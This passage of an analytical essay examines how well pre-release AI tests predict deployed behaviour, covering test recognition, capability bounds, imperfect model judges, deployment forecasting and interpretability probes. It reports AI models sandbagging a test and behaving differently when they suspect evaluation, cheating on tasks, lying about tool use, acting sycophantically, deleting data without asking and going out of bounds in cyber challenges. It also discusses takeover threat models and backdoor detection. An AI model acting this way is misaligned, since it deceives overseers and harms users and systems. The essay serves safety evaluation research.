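Another proposal is for developers to give a team of trusted experts access to two settings, one that copies a test and one with real powers, such as the ability to submit jobs to working computers. The experts try to work out which is which. Because the developers trust them, they can explore the dangerous setting, which would be reckless with an untrusted model. If the experts do no better than chance, the developers have some evidence that a model of roughly human ability would also fail.

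This argument by analogy assumes that the team is at least as good at the task as the model. That is already doubtful in one respect, because language models are surprisingly good at inferring where a text came from. Developers can partly make up for this by training a classifier, built on the model itself, on the experts' labelled records. The classifier combines the model's sensitivity to text with evidence that people gathered. But it is limited to what the experts thought to examine, and a model might use its own inferences to look elsewhere.

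The approach is expensive, and its designers do not expect it to work for systems well beyond human ability. This limit may already matter for some skills. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI judged that both GPT-6.2 models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, so a team of people may not be able to explore a computer system more thoroughly than these models could. For less capable models, even a rough bound of this kind would be useful, because the developers could keep improving a test until the experts could no longer recognise it.

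### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that comes from outside a scenario's story, such as how someone will grade the result. OpenAI says that metagaming is harmless in itself, but that a model would need it to get around monitoring or safety training.

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, during a biology test in which it was told that a high score would prevent its release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, but then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and answered correctly. Someone who saw only the answers would have judged it more honest than its first plan warranted.

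The Petri results suggest that such cases may not be typical. Stated awareness of being tested fell by about half in the Claude models, but most of the models tested misbehaved about as often as before. If the models had been behaving well mainly because they recognised the tests, more convincing tests should have produced more misbehaviour. The evidence is not very strong, because the models failed to notice some of the subtler opportunities to misbehave, which could have hidden a real increase.

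After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that is harder to interpret. It checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it may attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects to a related test, in which OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut to the answer. It calls the situation contrived and probably easy to recognise, and reports that Astra reasoned about its grading in half of the runs.

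Astra may have scored zero because it has better judgement than Sol or because it recognised a trap, and repeating the test would not show which. A later note to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Sol's result is easier to interpret. Sol went out of bounds in about half of the cases, so whatever it recognised about the test did not stop it.

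## Can people test abilities they lack or did not foresee?

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score was hard to interpret because it concerned what the model chose to do. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and a success on one is easier to interpret. A model that breaks into a computer has the ability to break into that computer. If it doesn't get in, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have gone about it the wrong way. (It may also have recognised the test and held back.)

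### What a failed test leaves open

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. A buffer overflow is a common programming fault that lets an attacker overwrite a program's memory. Researchers on another project then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and returns their results. The model then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

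Anyone who took the 5% as a ceiling underestimated it by a factor of 20. More trials would only have narrowed the error bar around 5%, because the method that worked was outside the range of methods the first tests covered.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model can learn from what it reads while it works, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task in testing might still learn enough to complete it. Testers also look only for abilities they have thought of. A language model also trained on genomic data, for instance, might spot biological threats that people would miss.

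### When a failure does give an upper bound

If testers have better access to a model than any later user, try harder, and still can't get it to do something, that is good evidence that users won't either. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse, where the only abilities that matter are those a human attacker can bring out. Testers could use a version without safety training, or fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the dangerous task. They can outdo an amateur much more easily than a government, and they lose their advantage in access if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them.

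Outside testers had some of these advantages in 2026. For a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning. The list of what OpenAI provided does not include fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested OpenAI's newest models with their cyber safeguards switched off. But *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested that model for only four days in November, and determined users will have far longer.

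Testers also use less computing power than an attacker might. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports models' "time horizons", the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time human experts take. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. It allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

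Testers can run out of tasks hard enough to find a model's limits. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six every time. Such results put almost no upper limit on the estimate of a model's ability. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. One estimate of its time horizon on software tasks was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider the figure robust. It depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, and Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, which is a real ability but not the one the task's designers wanted to measure.

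For a system that acts on its own, testers need to do more than outdo human attackers, because the system might use abilities that no person has managed to bring out. Fine-tuning can counter deliberate underperformance if testers have examples of success to train on, but nobody has examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

### Grading work that is better than the grader's

The results also have to be marked. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often use another model as the judge. Researchers correct for the judge's mistakes by having experts label a small random sample. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how many expert labels a judge can save.

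In their set-up, each answer has a true score $s$, which is 1 if the answer is good and 0 if it is bad, and the judge gives it a score $\tilde s$, also 0 or 1. Experts supply $n$ true scores and the judge supplies a much larger number $N$ of cheap ones. The standard correction is

$$\text{estimate} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j).$$

The first sum is the judge's average, and the second uses the experts' sample to remove the judge's bias. A refined version mixes this estimate with the plain average of the expert labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method in this set-up has a lower variance. Even with unlimited judge scores, it makes $n$ expert labels worth at most

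$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right no more often than the model it judges (and at least half the time). The judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

The running example shows why. Suppose the coding agent does 90% of its tasks properly and the judge is right about 90% of them. In a favourable case, the judge catches every bad result but also flags an equal number of good ones. It then flags 20% of the results, half of which are actually bad, and only an expert can tell which half. The variance per expert label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge and 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 with it, so 1,000 labels with the judge give the same precision as 1,800 without it.

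This is a serious limit for rare failures. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge whose error rate is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the judged model's can multiply the value of the labels by at most $2/\varepsilon$. If the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes and the developers want to use a tenth as many expert labels, the judge must be wrong no more than once in 5,000 episodes.

A judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time can still misstate a model's score by 15 percentage points. It can even rank models backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and also on some questions where the judge is wrong. The judge marks those extra right answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

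In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when a leading model judged a weaker one. The theorem also applies to human graders who are less accurate than the model.

There are ways around the limit, which assumes that the experts check a random sample. In the example above, they would do much better to check only flagged results, if they knew that the judge missed no failures. To find that out, they would have to check unflagged results too. Even if they checked 1,000 of those and found no failures, the miss rate could still be 0.3% by the rule of three. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when developers can train a specialised judge that is more accurate than the model.

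Later researchers have mostly tried to get more reliable results from imperfect judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. This helps if those rates also hold for the new model's answers, which is another bridge assumption. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, treat that as a problem of "future-proofing" judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), correcting a cheap judge for bias was often better value than paying for a frontier judge when the aim was to pick the best few candidates, though the frontier judge could find all of them. Picking the best candidates is easier than establishing a failure rate, because a judge can rank candidates correctly even if all its scores are too high.

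All of these methods assume that an expert can supply the right answer. If nobody can, $n$ is zero and there are no answers to correct the judge with. But people can often check work they couldn't have done. A computer can verify a proof that no mathematician had found, and testers can see that a model has broken into a network even if they didn't know a way in.

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, is an open-ended test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Two models found their own routes, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. Open-ended tests can therefore reveal abilities that the testers did not foresee, at least in an area they had already thought to test.

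### Predicting the next model from the last one

Developers want to know that a dangerous ability is coming before any model has it. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual plan as watching for precursors, easier abilities that should appear first. The plan works only if the precursor appears early enough for developers to detect it in a test before the dangerous ability appears. The two might also appear together, for instance if one improvement in training produces both.

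Researchers can predict the losses of larger models fairly well from those of smaller ones, but they have found it harder to predict success at particular tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

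AISI had checked that the February estimate did not depend on any single model. Leaving out any one model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but it could test only how well the curve fitted the models already included. Extrapolating to the next model had the same weakness as King and Zeng's extreme counterfactuals.

Performance on Zero Energy changed more abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive wrote that he had expected it to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

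A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no security team was defending the network. These conditions made the test easier than a real attack, but they do not obviously explain why one model failed and its successors succeeded. AISI notes that Sol might have got in with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures do not set an upper limit on its ability. Even twelve failures in a row would be consistent with a 22% success rate under the same conditions.

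Other tests show a smaller difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular describes giving both models graded challenges in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Irregular, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Irregular, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Irregular, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
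| AISI, Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Simple arithmetic can reconcile the two patterns. An earlier AISI simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to recover from them, would complete all 32 in 3% of runs. At 99% per step, it would complete them in 72%. Real models can recover from errors, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement in each step can turn near-certain failure into usual success over a long task. A forecaster would therefore do better to track the steps than the completed attacks, but this requires knowing what the steps are, and in Zero Energy nobody did because the designers hadn't planted any.

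### The first attempt that has to succeed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can check the most important prediction of this kind in time. They divide AI development into a period before any AI is powerful enough to kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and a period after, when an AI could succeed if it tried and so must never try. In the second period, developers have to rely on safety methods they tested in the first, and if those methods fail, nobody survives to correct them.

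In their online supplement, which appears in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. If you made your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his power, the townspeople could still throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to read an AI's mind, or convince it that it has a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods depend on a theory of how minds work, which would itself be untested in the new conditions. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with space probes, but only when they understand very well what they are building.

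In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Collier objects that the argument needs a sudden jump from weak to overwhelmingly powerful AI. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she argues, people get more than one attempt. She notes that Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on such a jump.

An alignment researcher in the LessWrong discussion develops the objection by arguing that there will be many Bobs, each a little more capable and with a little more real power than the last. A tendency to act covertly should also grow gradually and cause visible failures well before any model could take over. It would be strange for one generation of models to hide its aims perfectly and wait for a later generation to act while still making mistakes at everything else. If people fail, the researcher expects it to be because they "had many shots and missed them all".

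Other participants answer that even if progress is continuous, there is still a first system that could really take over. People can improve their monitoring after every earlier failure, but they get only one chance to use it against such a system. These participants also worry that developers patch each visible failure without fixing its cause, so falling failure rates look like progress.

Small steps between models keep each new model close to the last tested case, but the smoothness assumption could still fail. An AI's incentives could change abruptly once it has a real chance of success, as a single permission can change what a coding agent is able to destroy.

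The Zero Energy results count against relying on small steps. A developer who had seen only Sol's record would have had no successful attack to learn from before a model arrived that succeeded every time. Irregular's scores would have given some warning, but not of how much the success rate on complete attacks would rise. These results are about ability, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares' argument also depends on a claim about what an AI would do with that ability.

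The attack on Hugging Face supports the reply on that point. OpenAI's agents misbehaved conspicuously, and people learned from it, long before any model could take over the world. The attack is weaker evidence about a model that would wait to misbehave, because such a model would not appear in the record of failures while it waited.

Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that gradual progress does not directly test the last step, to an AI with a real chance of taking over, and Collier goes too far in claiming that their whole argument depends on a sudden jump. But the lack of a test does not show that the step will fail. As one participant in the discussion remarks, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. How confident anyone should be depends on whether such an AI resembles its predecessors in the ways that matter, and testing the predecessors is not enough to establish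 that.

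## How well have tests before release predicted behaviour afterwards?

There is no record of what an AI does when it has a real chance of taking over. Companies do have records for ordinary chatbots and coding agents, because they test each new model before release and can then watch how it behaves with millions of users. But they rarely publish the test results alongside the later behaviour, so the evidence is mainly one large study at OpenAI and a handful of failures that companies explained afterwards.

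### High scores and real use

Bengio and colleagues reviewed the earlier evidence in February 2026 and concluded that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. One reason is that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score.

In two studies, models behaved badly despite good benchmark scores. In one, researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. In the other, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical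 interactions.

Bengio and colleagues infer from the warm models that some harms appear only during deployment. I think the study better supports the narrower conclusion that the benchmarks tested the wrong thing.

Researchers found the errors by experiment, and a developer could run the same experiment before release. The medical study does concern real use, but Bengio and colleagues do not give the rate of unsafe answers. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the benchmark results were badly misleading or only slightly too favourable.

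The results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, depend on who the testers are, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. Testers with limited access or resources often miss faults, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

### Forecasting GPT-5.4

To measure the gap between tests and use, researchers must record a predicted failure rate before they see the real one. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They had it write the next reply in real conversations that users had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as help with violent crimes or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. The share of replies with each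 failure was the predicted rate. After the release, the same grader checked GPT-5.4's real replies.

The researchers also applied the method retrospectively to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In total they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

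The GPT-5.4 forecast was blind, but Williams and colleagues finished it after the release. They registered a first version on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

Across the three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

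The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are about a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets their order roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 will have the same failure rates as GPT-5.2.

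Williams and colleagues had planned to compare the simulation with this assumption of no change, and it did no better overall. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation won on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Some of its forecasts were very good and others were badly wrong:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
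| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, also became three times as common, but the simulation had predicted a steep fall. A developer who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved, when the actual rate was 21 times the predicted one.

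The simulation was most useful when behaviour changed a lot. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. This is partly unavoidable, since assuming no change works well when little changes. The pattern is also of limited use to developers, because they don't know before release which rates will change a lot.

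### Difficult prompts

OpenAI's system cards report how new models handle difficult prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with the simulation for harmful content. Among 13 large changes over the three releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92%) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54%). When small changes are included, the simulation was correct 20 times out of 27 and the difficult prompts 16 times.

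Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The simulation got all four right and the difficult prompts got two. Across all 13 changes, the prompts missed six, three of which concerned extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts for that category, so they could not predict a change in either direction.

Tests on difficult prompts can give a wrong picture of real use because a new model may do better on cases that earlier models failed and worse on cases they handled well, or the reverse. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures involving violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real use.

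Forecasts from the difficult prompts came closer to matching the simulation's accuracy in predicting actual rates. The simulation was more accurate for 6 of 9 kinds of harmful content in GPT-5.4 (p = 0.047). After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found mistakes in the figures for both competing forecasts. Correcting the mistakes improved both forecasts, and they say the p-value should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

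### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because the new model's users have different conversations. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies both in GPT-5.2's conversations and in its own real ones. If the redone replies to its own users differed from those it had really given, the difference must come from the simulation (or from chance). Any difference between the two sets of simulated replies must come from the conversations.

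The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation was inaccurate mainly because it generated replies through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, the next forecasts should be considerably better.

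The error from changed conversations was modest, as the overlap condition would suggest. GPT-5.4 came out about three months after GPT-5.2, and people used the two models in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about a step change in what a model can do, such as a new tool that leads people to give it new kinds of work.

In the running example, if an earlier version of the coding agent has already worked with customers' live databases, its developers could replay those tasks with the new version and learn something about $r_{\text{database}}$. But developers have to release the first version to have database access without any such records.

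OpenAI says the method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations.

The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment at a rate above about 3 per 100,000 replies, and they found none. That finding depends on their audit noticing any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only positive evidence that it would is that the audit, run in retrospect, would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. The limit is also loose for such a popular product. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur about 70,000 times a day.

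Another weakness is that the same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If it cannot detect some kind of deception, it will miss it both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate. For several behaviours, the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, which may be less informative in future models.

### Older conversations and longer tasks

Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Even though the WildChat conversations were two or three years out of date, the method correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

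In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and found a correlation of 0.65. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents as for the rest. A few very large errors probably account for much of that figure, since 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of about 11. It still makes sense that the errors were larger for these six behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting, so they included little of the long, tool-heavy work that agents do.

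There is less evidence about agents, even with private data. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, using simulated tools. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, its failure rates were close to those in the original runs. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories, but did not report how it actually behaved.

OpenAI later used the method for GPT-6 Astra, on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The difference is too large to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 0.76% of the original runs by various models, so the replay may have been less convincing to Astra than real work.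 OpenAI treats the result as a signal about use inside the company, not as a direct measure of safety outside it.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

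OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. The automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

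The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Poor overlap was not the cause, since the test involved real users with their own questions, which is about as close to real use as a test can get. OpenAI believes that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped cause the problem, so the test shared a bias with the training. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but with the same bias.

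### Faults that users noticed first in 2026

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its own staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. It eventually traced them to three changes. Willison (2026) points out that the faults were in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. A test of the model alone would not cover that software.

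One change, on March 26, was supposed to clear the agent's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software keep clearing it at every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Automated tests rarely pause for an hour, so they may not have covered this situation.

In another change, Anthropic instructed the agent to keep its final responses to 100 words or less. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests during the investigation found a 3% drop. The company reversed the change after four days. Such a small drop is easy to miss. If an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, developers who test each version on a separate set of tasks need nearly 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

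A behaviour can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to count it. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for "goblin" to be included in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. This did not look alarming, but the habit returned more strongly in later models. By the release of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's coding app contained an instruction never to mention goblins, trolls or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

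These cases cannot show how often tests miss something, because they are all failures that people noticed and companies chose to explain, and most were mild. Subtle failures, or ones that users have no reason to complain about, are probably underrepresented. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

Developers often test for a behaviour only after it has caused trouble. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, and after the attack on Hugging Face it began building tests of whether agents make unwanted contact with one another. In one of these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions from a simulated message board 52% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

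Even after a model passes one test, a new test can find a closely related failure. Astra never attacked the forbidden target that OpenAI planted in its own cybersecurity test. But when AISI gave it simulated cybersecurity challenges that did not say whether the internet was off limits, it went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. Explicitly forbidding internet access reduced this to 2 in 500. Astra often considered that the challenges might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

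## Can evidence from inside the system, or a proof, fill the gap?

Reading GPT-6 Astra's activations might have shown how much its suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behaviour in AISI's challenges. The two-model argument does not rule out such white-box evidence, because it concerns testers who see only behaviour. The safe coding agent and its unsafe copy act alike in every test, but their weights or code must differ somewhere, or they would be the same system. In Santos-Grueiro's grid of lava, a tester who could read the agents' computations would know which of them needs the guardrails without removing any.

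A proof could go further, because a proof about a program's code can cover every input at once, including inputs nobody has tried.

### What a probe can measure

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether some condition holds inside the model, such as whether it has recognised a test. Researchers train the probe on examples where they know the answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal while the model works.

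Srivastava calculates how much a probe would help with a hidden switch that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs. Let $\alpha_1$ be the chance that the probe flags an input that turns the switch on, and $\alpha_0$ the chance that it correctly passes an input that does not. The probe's quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If the switch is on in a share $p$ of real episodes, the probe flags a share

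$$q = \gamma p + (1-\alpha_0),$$

so developers can work back from $q$ to $p$. With both chances at 90%, $\gamma$ is 0.8. If the probe flags 14% of real episodes, the switch is on in (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8, or 5%, of them.

The deployment risk also depends on how much harm the model does with the switch on and off. Srivastava's theorem states that developers can estimate the risk to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\eta$, from

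$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the developers will tolerate, not the frequency of triggers.) With $\gamma = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.05$, this gives 11,250 × 5.48, or about 62,000.

The frequency of triggers in the tests, which dominated the black-box bounds, does not appear in this formula. But the probe has not removed the need for overlap. The theorem requires 62,000 samples from real use as well as 62,000 from the tests, and Srivastava lists access to real use among the limitations. Developers who had real episodes and could score the outcomes would do better to average the scores. The inequality that Srivastava uses in the proof shows that they would need only

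$$\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \approx 740$$

episodes. A probe is more useful when developers have real episodes but cannot tell which of them caused harm.

The test samples are also a problem, because developers must use them to estimate how much harm the model does with the switch on. If one test in 10,000 turns it on, 62,000 tests contain about six such cases, mixed in with about 6,200 false alarms. The proof treats the average over the flagged tests as if it were based on all 62,000. Because of an algebra error, the correction meant to recover the harm with the switch on also gives the wrong result, which is that harm multiplied by $p$. The 62,000 figure is therefore only an illustration, and no number of tests is enough if none of them can turn the switch on.

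Before release, developers have to use a substitute for real episodes. Srivastava shows that this can add an error of up to $\tau L$, where $L$ is the extra harm from a trigger and $\tau$ is the largest difference between the probability of any set of situations in the substitute and its probability in real use. The coding agent's tests leave out the 5% of its work that involves live databases, so $\tau$ is 0.05. If a trigger always causes a failure that would not otherwise happen, the extra error can reach 5 percentage points, which is the width of the worst-case range without a probe.

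### Trusting a probe where nobody has checked it

The probe's 90% accuracy comes from examples with known answers. Suppose the switch produces a different pattern of activations when the agent has a live database, and the probe flags episodes with the switch on only as often as harmless ones. It then flags 10% of all episodes, and the formula gives $p = 0$. The developers would conclude that the switch is never on, even though it is on in 5% of real episodes.

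A probe is a trained model, so its accuracy can change in a new domain. Garg and colleagues' result also applies to it, so unlabelled data from the new domain do not determine that accuracy without further assumptions. Anyone who relies on the probe in untested situations needs a bridge assumption about how the probed model represents things internally.

That assumption may still be easier to defend than one about behaviour. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a small set of directions in the activations affected answers on many unrelated subjects. If a model represents "this is a test" or "I am deceiving the user" in the same way everywhere, a probe could work in situations where the model's behaviour would be new. Developers can look for evidence of this by leaving whole kinds of situation out of the probe's training and then testing the probe on those situations. They can also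 alter the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

A probe can detect only what is present in the activations when it reads them. In a sandbox, it may therefore detect that an agent is waiting for a real opportunity, but it would miss an agent's misunderstanding of a command for live databases if the agent never uses that misunderstanding there.

Developers also have to decide what to look for before they train a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids this by training one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model represented a situation as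 an evaluation without stating this in its output. The researchers confirmed their findings by independent methods, which matters because the training rewards descriptions that allow the activation to be rebuilt, whether or not they are true. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this tool than the baselines. This is good evidence that the tool helps auditors find planted faults, but faults that arise in ordinary training may look different.

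### Where interpretability stands

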